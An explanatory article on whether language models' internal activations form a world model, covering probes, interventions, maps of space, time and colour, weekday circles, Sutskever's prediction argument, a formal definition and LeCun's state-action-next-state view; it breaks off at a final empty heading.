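# Do the Internal Representations of Language Models Amount to a World Model?

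## Transformers, activations and the term "world model"

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, and only to predict the text. Even so, researchers who examine the numbers a network computes while making a prediction find that related concepts produce similar numbers, and that the arrangement of these numbers often mirrors relations in the world. Some researchers call this arrangement a world model. Others reserve the term for a system that predicts the effects of actions, or that keeps track of an object when the current text doesn't mention it. They disagree partly about what happens inside the networks and partly about what should count as a world model.

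### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. To process the unfinished sentence "The capital of Italy is", software first splits it into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network has a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the rows for these five. Each row is the starting value of a vector called the token's residual stream, which the network's layers then update by adding to it.

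Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply the sum of the starting row and the outputs of all the layers so far, and what one layer has added stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In small models the vector has hundreds of entries, in large ones it can have tens of thousands. A layer consists of an attention part and a feed-forward part, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token in a single line:

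new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention carries information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the token "is", a head compares the query of "is" with the key of every token up to and including "is". The comparison is a dot product (multiply the entries pairwise and add up the results), divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Suppose the scores are 3 for "Italy", 1 for "capital" and 0 for the other three tokens. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "Italy" a share of about 78 per cent, "capital" 11 per cent and the rest 4 per cent each. The head mixes the five values in these proportions and, after one more matrix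 multiplication, adds the result to the residual stream of "is", which now carries information about Italy. The vector of "capital" receives nothing from "Italy", because a token can draw only on itself and on tokens before it.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the token's vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential interpretation of this step, in which the columns of the first matrix act as pattern detectors and the rows of the second hold what the layer adds when a pattern occurs.

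GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, stacks 96 such layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector for "is" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In a well-trained model, "Rome" should get a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

### Weights, activations and cached keys and values

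The numbers in these matrices and in the starting table are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same between conversations unless the developers retrain the model. The sentence about Italy does not contain the name of the capital, so the network must get "Rome" from its weights.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token of its input. Activations depend on both the weights and the text. For example, when the network processes a story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer, its weights don't change, so the location of the keys can affect the next word only through the activations.

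*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that predicting the next token requires the keys and values of all the tokens so far, but only the newest token's query. Software therefore stores the old keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, and discards the old queries. The cache saves time but adds no information, because the network would compute the same keys and values again from the same text and weights.

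The network also shares its weights across all tokens, whereas the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text (*Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, 2026). For Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) puts the cache for 2,048 tokens at about 1 GiB, or roughly half a megabyte per token. At two bytes each, the model's seven billion weights occupy about 14 gigabytes, so the cache for a batch of texts totalling about 27,000 tokens would take up as much memory as the weights. *OneComp* (2026) also notes that the cache can outgrow the weights when texts are long or batches are large.

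The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. A conversation from last week is outside it and does not affect the next token, unless retraining on that conversation has changed the model's weights or software has copied it back into the context window.

### Reading and changing activations

An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, so it is natural to describe activations geometrically. A cluster is a group of activations that lie close together, usually because their inputs share a concept. A direction is a line in the space along which one property increases or decreases. Ferrando and colleagues give the classic example, from 2013 work by Mikolov and colleagues on word vectors, which are simpler than a transformer's activations. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the difference to the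 vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris", so the difference behaves like a direction for "capital of".

To find out whether activations contain information about a given property of the world, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the network's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that activations had only two entries and that a researcher recorded the activation at the end of each of four sentences about a door.

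| Sentence | Activation | Twice the first entry minus the second |
|---|---|---|
| She pushed the door open. | (2, 1) | 3 |
| The door stood open all night. | (3, 3) | 3 |
| He pulled the door shut. | (1, 2) | 0 |
| The door stayed closed all day. | (2, 4) | 0 |

A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the entries to separate open doors from closed ones. Neither entry separates them on its own, and the open doors don't form a cluster, since (2, 1) is nearer to the closed door at (1, 2) than to the other open door at (3, 3). The multipliers 2 and −1 give 3 for every open door and 0 for every closed one, and a cut-off at 1.5 completes the classifier. The researcher finds such multipliers by adjusting them to minimise errors on labelled examples, while the language model stays frozen, and then tests the probe on new sentences. A new activation of (4, 6) would score 2, so the probe would predict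 an open door. The pair (2, −1) is also the direction along which "open" increases. If the property is a quantity, such as the latitude of a city, a regression replaces the cut-off.

The probe should be simple. In *Language Models as World Models*, a lecture at the Brains, Minds and Machines summer course, Andreas (2024) pointed out that a large network used as the probe might learn to work out the state of the door by itself, and its success would then be evidence about the probe. A linear probe can do little more than translate information that the activations already contain. Its accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. In one of Andreas's experiments, the texts described someone pouring liquids between beakers, and a probe recovered the final state of about 75 per cent of the beakers, but assuming that no beaker ever changes already gives 63 per cent. Other researchers shuffle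 the labels and check that the probe then fails, because the success of a probe that can learn arbitrary labels is weak evidence about the network.

Even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation between activations and the world. Ferrando and colleagues stress that it provides no evidence that the network uses the information for its own predictions. To test that, researchers use interventions, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the toy case, subtracting 0.6 times the direction (2, −1) from the open door's activation (3, 3) gives (1.8, 3.6). This scores 0, like a closed door, and the part of the activation at right angles to the direction is unchanged. The network then continues from the altered activation. If it relies on this direction, the story should continue as though the door were shut, for example with a character opening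 it.

Activation patching, another kind of intervention, copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher could run the network on "The capital of France is", save the activation at "France" in some middle layer, paste it over the activation at "Italy" in the original sentence, and see whether the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Such results are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but they need careful interpretation. Ferrando and colleagues warn that artificial values can push a network outside the range of activations that real text produces, and that later components sometimes compensate for the change. So if an intervention has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network ignores the property, and an effect from a very unnatural activation may reveal little about how the network normally works.

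### Internal models before language models

The idea that a mind works with an internal model is older than artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best before acting. Early AI researchers took up the idea and wrote such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a table, but nobody managed to extend hand-written models to more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected them altogether, arguing that the world is its own best model.

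In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people still cite as proof that any capable system must contain a model. They considered a regulator, a device that keeps some outcome as steady as possible while a system around it changes. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem says that any optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system, meaning that each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator, although several states of the system may share one. A very simple device can meet this condition. For example, a thermostat that is either on or off meets it if the only states of the room that matter are "too cold" and "warm enough".

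The theorem does not settle the matter for neural networks. Its proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, although Conant and Ashby claimed in their title that every good regulator must be a model. Nothing guarantees that a trained network with billions of weights is optimal or as simple as it could be. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly and that the mappings involve no chance, whereas a language model receives a partial and sometimes false description in words. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) take up Conant and Ashby's idea of a structural match and propose their own formal definition, but they consider the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks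 because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice.

Virgo and colleagues fix part of this with a new version of the theorem that allows for limited perception. But their version shows only that an outside observer can interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them, and it allows the regulator's model to be trivial. It doesn't establish what a probe would find inside the system, so researchers have to examine a language model's internals directly.

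The term "world model" entered machine learning through research on agents, which are programs that choose actions. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber used it for recurrent networks, which take their own earlier results as input. His networks predicted future states from observations, and an agent learned from those predictions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the approach in 2018 with agents that learned to drive virtual cars and play video games inside simulations that their own networks generated. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, still uses the definition that came from this work. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell summarises a world model as something that takes the current state and an action and computes a representation from which one can predict the next state, or the probabilities of several possible next states.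 The architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 belongs to the same line of research.

Researchers use the term differently for language models, which are trained only on text, with no explicit actions or separate record of states. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, nevertheless argued that a network which predicts text well enough must learn "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world behind the text. Experiments such as those on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in a board game, provided some evidence for this claim. Critics replied that the networks approximately retrieve what they have memorised. The two camps do not always mean the same thing by the term. Among the definitions Mitchell collects from the literature, one requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world, while another requires them to preserve the causal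 structure of the environment as far as the agent's tasks need it, so a network could meet the first definition but not the second.

### Look-up table, map, orrery, simulator

Jacob Andreas, the MIT researcher who gave the lecture on probes, says that models differ in which questions they can answer and how much work they leave to the person asking. He proposes that we stop treating whether a system has a world model as a yes-or-no question, and uses models of the solar system as his example.

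Mitchell, reporting a blog post by Andreas, ranks the look-up table lowest. It stores answers to a fixed set of questions and can answer no others. A map improves on this because its user can derive answers that nobody wrote down. For example, a chart of the eight planets' distances from the Sun contains only eight numbers, but anyone can use them to work out how much farther out one planet lies than another, for all 28 pairs. But the chart is static, so it does not show where the planets will be in three weeks.

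An orrery is a mechanical model of the solar system with a crank that moves the planets along their paths in the right proportions. It can answer questions about how the planets move, but the user must first set it to the correct starting position. Its gears fix the orbits, so if Earth and Mars changed places, or if Mars had never existed, the user would have to take the device apart, calculate the new orbits and rebuild it. Questions like these require a simulator, which computes the motion of every body from the forces between them. A simulator can start from any arrangement, but it needs far more computation and a much fuller specification of the starting conditions.

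| Grade | A question it can answer | A question beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Any question on its list | Any question not on its list |
| Map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? |
| Orrery | After today's eclipse, when is the next one? | What if Earth and Mars changed places? |
| Simulator | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were five per cent heavier? | Whatever depends on forces or bodies left out of the simulation |

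Andreas uses the scale to explain an odd result of his own group's interventions. The researchers could make a model write about Sundar Pichai as if he were an executive of Apple by altering its activation for "Sundar Pichai". The edit didn't change the representation of Google, so the model would still name Pichai when asked who runs Google. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged, whereas a simulator would have had to work out the consequences.

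One difficulty with the analogy is that maps and orreries have users. Mitchell asks what plays the user's part for a model inside a brain or a machine, and she regards the problem as poorly understood. In a transformer, the obvious candidate is the layers that take an activation as input and turn it into a prediction. An arrangement of activations that a researcher can read like a map might be useless to those layers, or they might use it for much more than a map could offer. How far up Andreas's scale the activations of language models reach is a separate question from which grade warrants the name "world model".

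## The view that structured activations are already a world model

Researchers who say a language model has a world model often mean that it has something like a map, an internal arrangement of cities, dates or colours that matches the arrangement in the world. A map is static, but it is still a model of the place it shows. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, also ranks the results on places and dates at the level of a map. Support for the view comes from a series of experiments on activations, Ilya Sutskever's argument about what predicting text requires, and a formal definition under which a map counts as a world model.

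### Clusters, arrangements and curves

People often treat three findings from these experiments as one. The first is that concepts form clusters. The second is that these clusters are sometimes arranged so that the distances and directions between them match relations in the world. The third is that some concepts lie on a curve, such as a circle.

A cluster by itself shows only which category an item belongs to. Suppose two networks with two-entry activations represented four cities as follows (the numbers are invented).

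| City | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Miami | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Oslo | (7, 4) | (8, 2) |
| Athens | (8, 2) | (7, 4) |

Both networks have an American cluster and a European cluster, so a probe for the continent would succeed on either. The second entry increases from south to north only in the first network, where Miami is at 1, Athens at 2, Seattle at 3 and Oslo at 4. The steps from Seattle to Miami and from Oslo to Athens are both (1, −2), so a single direction means "further south-east" on both continents.

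This lets a researcher work out a city's latitude from the latitudes of other cities, which the clusters alone don't allow. In the first network, Athens lies at Oslo plus Miami minus Seattle. The latitudes of those three cities are about 60, 26 and 48 degrees north, and 60 + 26 − 48 = 38, the latitude of Athens. In the second network, Athens lies at Seattle plus Oslo minus Miami, so the same method wrongly puts it at 82 degrees north. No linear probe could recover all four latitudes from the second network, although its clusters are just as good.

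*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also cites work by Park and colleagues in which categories and hierarchies of concepts form polytopes (triangles, pyramids and their higher-dimensional counterparts) whose geometry reflects how the concepts relate in meaning. But the case for a world model is strongest where researchers can compare the arrangement with something measured independently, such as latitude.

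### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world. They collected three sets of place names, with nearly 40,000 from around the world, 30,000 from the United States and 20,000 from New York City. They also collected 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 New York Times headlines. They ran each name or headline through Meta's Llama 2 models, saved the residual stream at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or date from it.

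The table gives their results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The other two columns give the proximity error, which is the fraction of items whose predictions land closer to a given item's true position than that item's own prediction does. Random guessing would give 0.5.

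| Dataset | R² | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

More flexible, non-linear probes did barely better (0.926 for the world), so a simple weighted sum can extract the information. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Asking for the place's latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the network computes the location whenever it reads the name.

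The last column of the table reports a test for the problem with clusters. A network might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then assign each country's average latitude and longitude to its feature and score well, but the geometry would come from the probe's training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one entire country missing and tested them on places in that country. A probe that had only memorised a position for each country would have no position for the missing one. The error more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far below the error expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong absolute position.

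Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network contains the geometry and that the probe only memorises how to convert it into human coordinates. They concede that features for larger regions that cross national borders could also explain the result. The New York map is poor, since its error is close to chance when a borough is left out. The evidence is better for dates, because leaving out a whole century of historical figures barely changed the error.

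Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose values track place or time. Fixing one such time neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They conclude only that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", and they say that a static map isn't itself a dynamic causal model.

### Colours

Colour is a harder case for a network that reads only text, because the relations between colours come from human vision. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. They located the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then put the 18 most common colour terms in sentences such as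 "the skirt is red" and extracted the activations for each term from three earlier language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

One test compared the two spaces without training a probe. The 18 terms form 153 pairs, and the researchers checked whether the pairs that look most alike also have the most similar activations. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking, BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. These correlations are modest but statistically significant, and they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. As an example of the similarity, the nearest neighbours of violet in both CIELAB and BERT include purple, lavender and pink, and olive and black are among the terms furthest away.

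In a second test, linear probes predicted each chip's CIELAB position, scoring 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA. The score is the share of variation explained minus the share explained when the chips have random positions. This test is weaker evidence about arrangement than the first, because each chip's input was an average of the activations for the words people had used for it, so a chip that most people called green had nearly the same input as the other green chips. A probe could do well by memorising roughly where each of the 18 words belongs, even if the words themselves had no meaningful arrangement. Vectors built from simple word counts scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on this test.

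The first test is therefore more informative, but Abdou and colleagues found that the agreement comes mostly from broad groups of similar colours, and that the order within the groups doesn't match consistently. So the models have some of the structure of human colour space, but they capture its broad groups better than the order within them.

### Features without labels

All these probes need a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a separate small network that researchers train on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of fixed vectors, d, called features:

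rebuilt activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + constant

Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation, plus a penalty for every non-zero entry in f. Because the penalty keeps the number of active features small, each one often represents something recognisable, such as computer code. Each feature is a vector with as many entries as an activation, so researchers can study the geometry of the features in the activation space.

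In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first searched the features of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, for parallelograms like the one formed by Seattle, Miami, Oslo and Athens in the first network. Examples would be man, woman, king and queen, or Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern. The search "found mostly noise". They then looked at early-layer activations for word pairs whose relations they already knew, but the shapes were still far from parallelograms. One reason was that the direction with the most variation mainly tracked word length, which differs between words such as "Austria" and "Switzerland".

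The shapes improved greatly after linear discriminant analysis removed such distractions. This method keeps the dimensions in which known groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. The improvement suggests that the relations are present underneath other information. But the method selects for tidy groups, so it produces some of the improvement itself.

Their larger-scale results are clearer. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and grouped about 16,000 features by how often they were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens. Then they grouped the features again by direction alone. The two groupings agreed more than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations in one test and 74 in another, and features for mathematics and code formed a region of their own. These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how closely the groupings match. The clusters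 show that features that occur in the same kind of document point in similar directions, which doesn't yet amount to a map of anything outside the documents.

### Circles of days and months

A straight line is a poor fit for the days of the week because it puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, each day can be a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees, from the next, and adding days becomes rotation. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Saturday is at 257. Adding three days gives 411 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51, so the answer is Tuesday.

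Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular representations in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many features that point in similar directions, because building every point from the same two features would incur too large a penalty. The researchers therefore grouped similar features, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle.

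They also tested whether a circle is one feature or two separate ones plotted together. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, because each can vary without the other. A circle passes because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values. The three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by irreducibility score among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features.

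The researchers then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. A network can evidently arrange days and months in a circle without being able to do the arithmetic that the circle would suit.

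In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the day or month to the position of another day or month on the circle, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays, so the predictions depend on the circular arrangement.

It is less certain whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously through the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little support for it. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B, and 99.8 per cent of the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the weekday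 circle. Within the plane, clock time moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation of a day partway towards its neighbour and checked which hour the model would predict after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The prediction barely changed, whereas a push of equal size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. This arrangement still matches the calendar, so it supports the claim of a map, but not the further claim that every point on the curve means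 something.

### Positions described in a sentence

Llama's location for Athens comes from its weights, because the prompt contains only the name. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied spatial relations that the prompt describes, such as "The cup is above the table." They combined 61 objects with six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) and recorded the activations of Llama 3.2 3B. If the model had an internal three-dimensional space, "below" should point the opposite way from "above", and "above and right" should be close to the sum of "above" and "right".

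In the full activation space, this was only partly true. At layer 24, "left" and "right" were within about 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but "above" and "below" were off by 63 degrees, and "in front" and "behind" by 84. The four diagonal relations in two dimensions, such as "above and right", were on average 67 degrees from the sums of their parts.

When Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to the few dimensions with the most variation, all three pairs came within about 12 degrees of exact opposites, and the average error for the diagonals fell to 6 degrees. Some of this improvement is legitimate, because the reduction removes information about cups and tables that is unrelated to direction. But the reduction also leaves much less room for a mismatch. Their results show that the model contains a small subspace with an orderly layout of directions, and that most of the activation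 is not organised that way.

### Sutskever's argument from prediction

The experiments revealed maps in particular places, and Sutskever offers a general reason to expect them. He explained it to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 (transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

He starts from the idea that people write about a world outside the text, which makes text "a projection of the world". Training a network to predict text also trains it to compress text. With a suitable code, a token the network gave a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token it gave a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten, so better predictions mean a shorter file. The regularities that allow compression come from whatever produced the text, including people's feelings, motives and circumstances. A network that compresses text very well must therefore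 represent that process, and the more accurate its predictions, the more faithful the representation.

Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel whose last page has the detective about to name the culprit, and the network has to predict the next word. Grammar shows that a name should follow, but picking the right name requires following the plot. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he accepted that prediction is statistics but argued that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them.

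The argument is persuasive for a near-perfect predictor. But actual networks are only good on average, and the culprit's name is one word in a long book, so a network could predict most of the novel well and still get the name wrong. The argument also leaves open what form the representation takes. It could be spread through the network in a way that no simple probe would detect, which is why the experiments on geometry matter. Sutskever later said in an interview (*Ilya Sutskever*, Patel, 2025) that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

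### A definition that a map can meet

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wrote their definition after hearing heated discussions where it was unclear what people were arguing about. They wanted criteria that experimenters could check, and they describe their definition as a version of Andreas's map grade.

The definition starts with a world, W. Some process of observation, α, turns the state of the world into the network's input, X. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, Z, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into the output, Y. The model, M, is a simplified version of the world. One way to get to M is to simplify the world directly, with a function φ. The other is to apply a read-out, g, to the activations. The activations contain a world model if both routes lead to the same result for every state w of the world:

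φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Their main example is a recurrent network that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Sutskever credits this result with shaping OpenAI's thinking before the first GPT model. The table sets out this example and Gurnee and Tegmark's map using the same scheme.

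| Part | Sentiment neuron | Map of the world |
|---|---|---|
| World, W | Reviewers and their feelings | The Earth and its places |
| Observation, α | Writing and collecting reviews | Naming and writing about places |
| Input, X | Text of a review | A place name |
| Activations, Z | Values of the neurons | Residual stream at the name's last token |
| Output, Y | Next character | Next token |
| Model, M | The writer's sentiment | Latitude and longitude |
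| Direct route, φ | A person judges the sentiment | Someone looks up the coordinates |
| Read-out, g | The value of one neuron | A linear probe |

Suppose a customer is furious about a broken kettle. A human judge who knows this would label her sentiment negative. When the network processes her review, the neuron takes a low value, which matches the judge's label. If the two match for nearly all reviews, the network has a world model of sentiment. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't require a perfect match, because trained networks are rarely exact, but they say that a looser match explains less of what the network does.

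Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise a researcher could choose any g, define φ as its output, and find a world model in every network. As with any probe, a complicated g might also compute the feature itself, even if the network does not. For g, "simple" can mean a linear function or the value of a single neuron. Simplicity is harder to specify for φ, because nobody has a mathematical description of, for example, a reviewer's feelings. The definition therefore accepts functions that a person can readily understand or carry out.

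These requirements still admit trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. They call a world model learned if no equally simple function could compute M directly from the input. They cite a mathematical result that, when n numbers describe a changing system, 2n + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole system. A network that receives such measurements might appear to have discovered the hidden system when the input already contained it. They have the same worry about text, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough model of some facts about the world. They say it will take more work to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's map is learned.

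A world model is emergent if no equally simple function could compute M from the output. This sense of "emergent" is unrelated to abilities that appear suddenly during training. If developers train a network to rate the sentiment of reviews, its activations will unsurprisingly contain sentiment, since the task requires it. The Amazon network, by contrast, only had to predict the next character.

The causal condition concerns how the model M affects the network's output. In its strongest form, M determines the output completely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this is possible for small networks that do modular addition, but unlikely for a system like ChatGPT. The weaker form requires only that some aspect of the output depend on M. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text.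 The neuron influences the tone without determining the next character. Engels and colleagues' interventions provide similar evidence for the weekday circles. The colour study measured only how well two spaces line up, so it didn't test the causal condition. Researchers have also tested the condition for Othello-GPT.

Finally, a world model can be local, meaning it works only for part of the world. For example, Andreas and two colleagues tuned a language model on descriptions of a narrow domain. They could read the state of the described situation from its activations, but nothing showed that they could do the same with unrelated text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone can expect to find in general-purpose systems.

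The definition concerns only what happens inside a network, so perfect performance doesn't guarantee a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking it up in a long enough table of move sequences, but under this definition it would not have a model of the game.

They also deliberately leave out actions and their results, which they defer to future work. For them, it is enough that a network represents the current state of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. If its activations contain the robot's position on a simple floor plan, and that position determines how the robot moves, then the network has a world model, even if it cannot predict where a left turn would lead. Conversely, the networks that Ha and Schmidhuber called world models in 2018 predict what will happen next, but they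 do not necessarily contain a world model in this sense.

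## The view that a world model must predict and persist

Researchers who build agents would tend to say that the robot vacuum cleaner with the floor plan has only a position estimate. They want a world model to let a machine predict what an action would do before taking it. Some critics of language models also require a lasting memory of particular things, so the robot would have to keep representing a sock under the sofa after its camera had turned away.

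### State, action, next state

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything about a situation that matters for what can happen next. A world model is a transition function, T, which takes a state s and an action a and gives the probability of each possible next state s′:

T(s′ | s, a)

Suppose the vacuum cleaner works in three rooms in a row, with the kitchen on the left, the hall in the middle and the study on the right. The action "left" moves it one room to the left, but a thick rug at the kitchen door stops it one time in ten.

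| Current state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Left | Hall (probability 1) |
| Hall | Left | Kitchen (0.9) or hall (0.1) |
| Kitchen | Left | Kitchen (1), because of the wall |

With this function, the robot can plan a route that nobody has shown it. Starting from the study, it feeds each predicted state back in as the next input. Two moves to the left take it to the kitchen with probability 0.9. A third move raises this to 0.99, because it gives the robot another chance if the rug stopped it in the hall. Planning means comparing imagined sequences like these and picking the one that best serves the goal. A floor plan isn't enough for this, because it shows the order of the rooms but not the effect of moving left or the chance that the rug will stop the robot.

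*AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, traces the idea to research on planning and control from 1975 and 1991. The neural network researcher Yann LeCun uses the same definition. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him describing a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika shorten this to "state, action, next state".

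LeCun's main argument for the definition is that such a model helps a system act in situations it has never faced. A system that only maps situations to responses needs training for every kind of situation it may meet. A planner can reuse one transition function for any goal, because it only has to search for actions whose predicted outcome matches the goal. LeCun also argues from safety. He told his audience at Brown that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous, and that almost none of today's AI agents can make such predictions. Researchers have directly tested the claim about today's agents, and it could be false even if his definition is right.

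### LeCun's 2022 architecture

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the six modules of LeCun's 2022 design for a whole agent. When the agent drives a car toward a junction, for example, the perception module estimates the current state from the sensors, including the speed of another car on the side road. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as keeping the same speed for three seconds. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and because the other driver may or may not stop, it has to represent more than one possible future.

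The cost module then assigns each predicted state a single number, its cost, for how bad it would be. Part of this module is hard-wired, for instance to penalise damage, and a trainable part called the critic estimates costs further ahead. A short-term memory stores the current and predicted states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. The actor adjusts the proposed sequence of actions to minimise the predicted cost, carries out only the first action, and repeats the process with new sensor data.

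Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare this cycle to model-predictive control, an established engineering method. The main difference is that engineers usually write the predictive model by hand, whereas LeCun's agent would learn it. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, and use this to improve a plan without trying it on a real road.

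### Prediction without pixels

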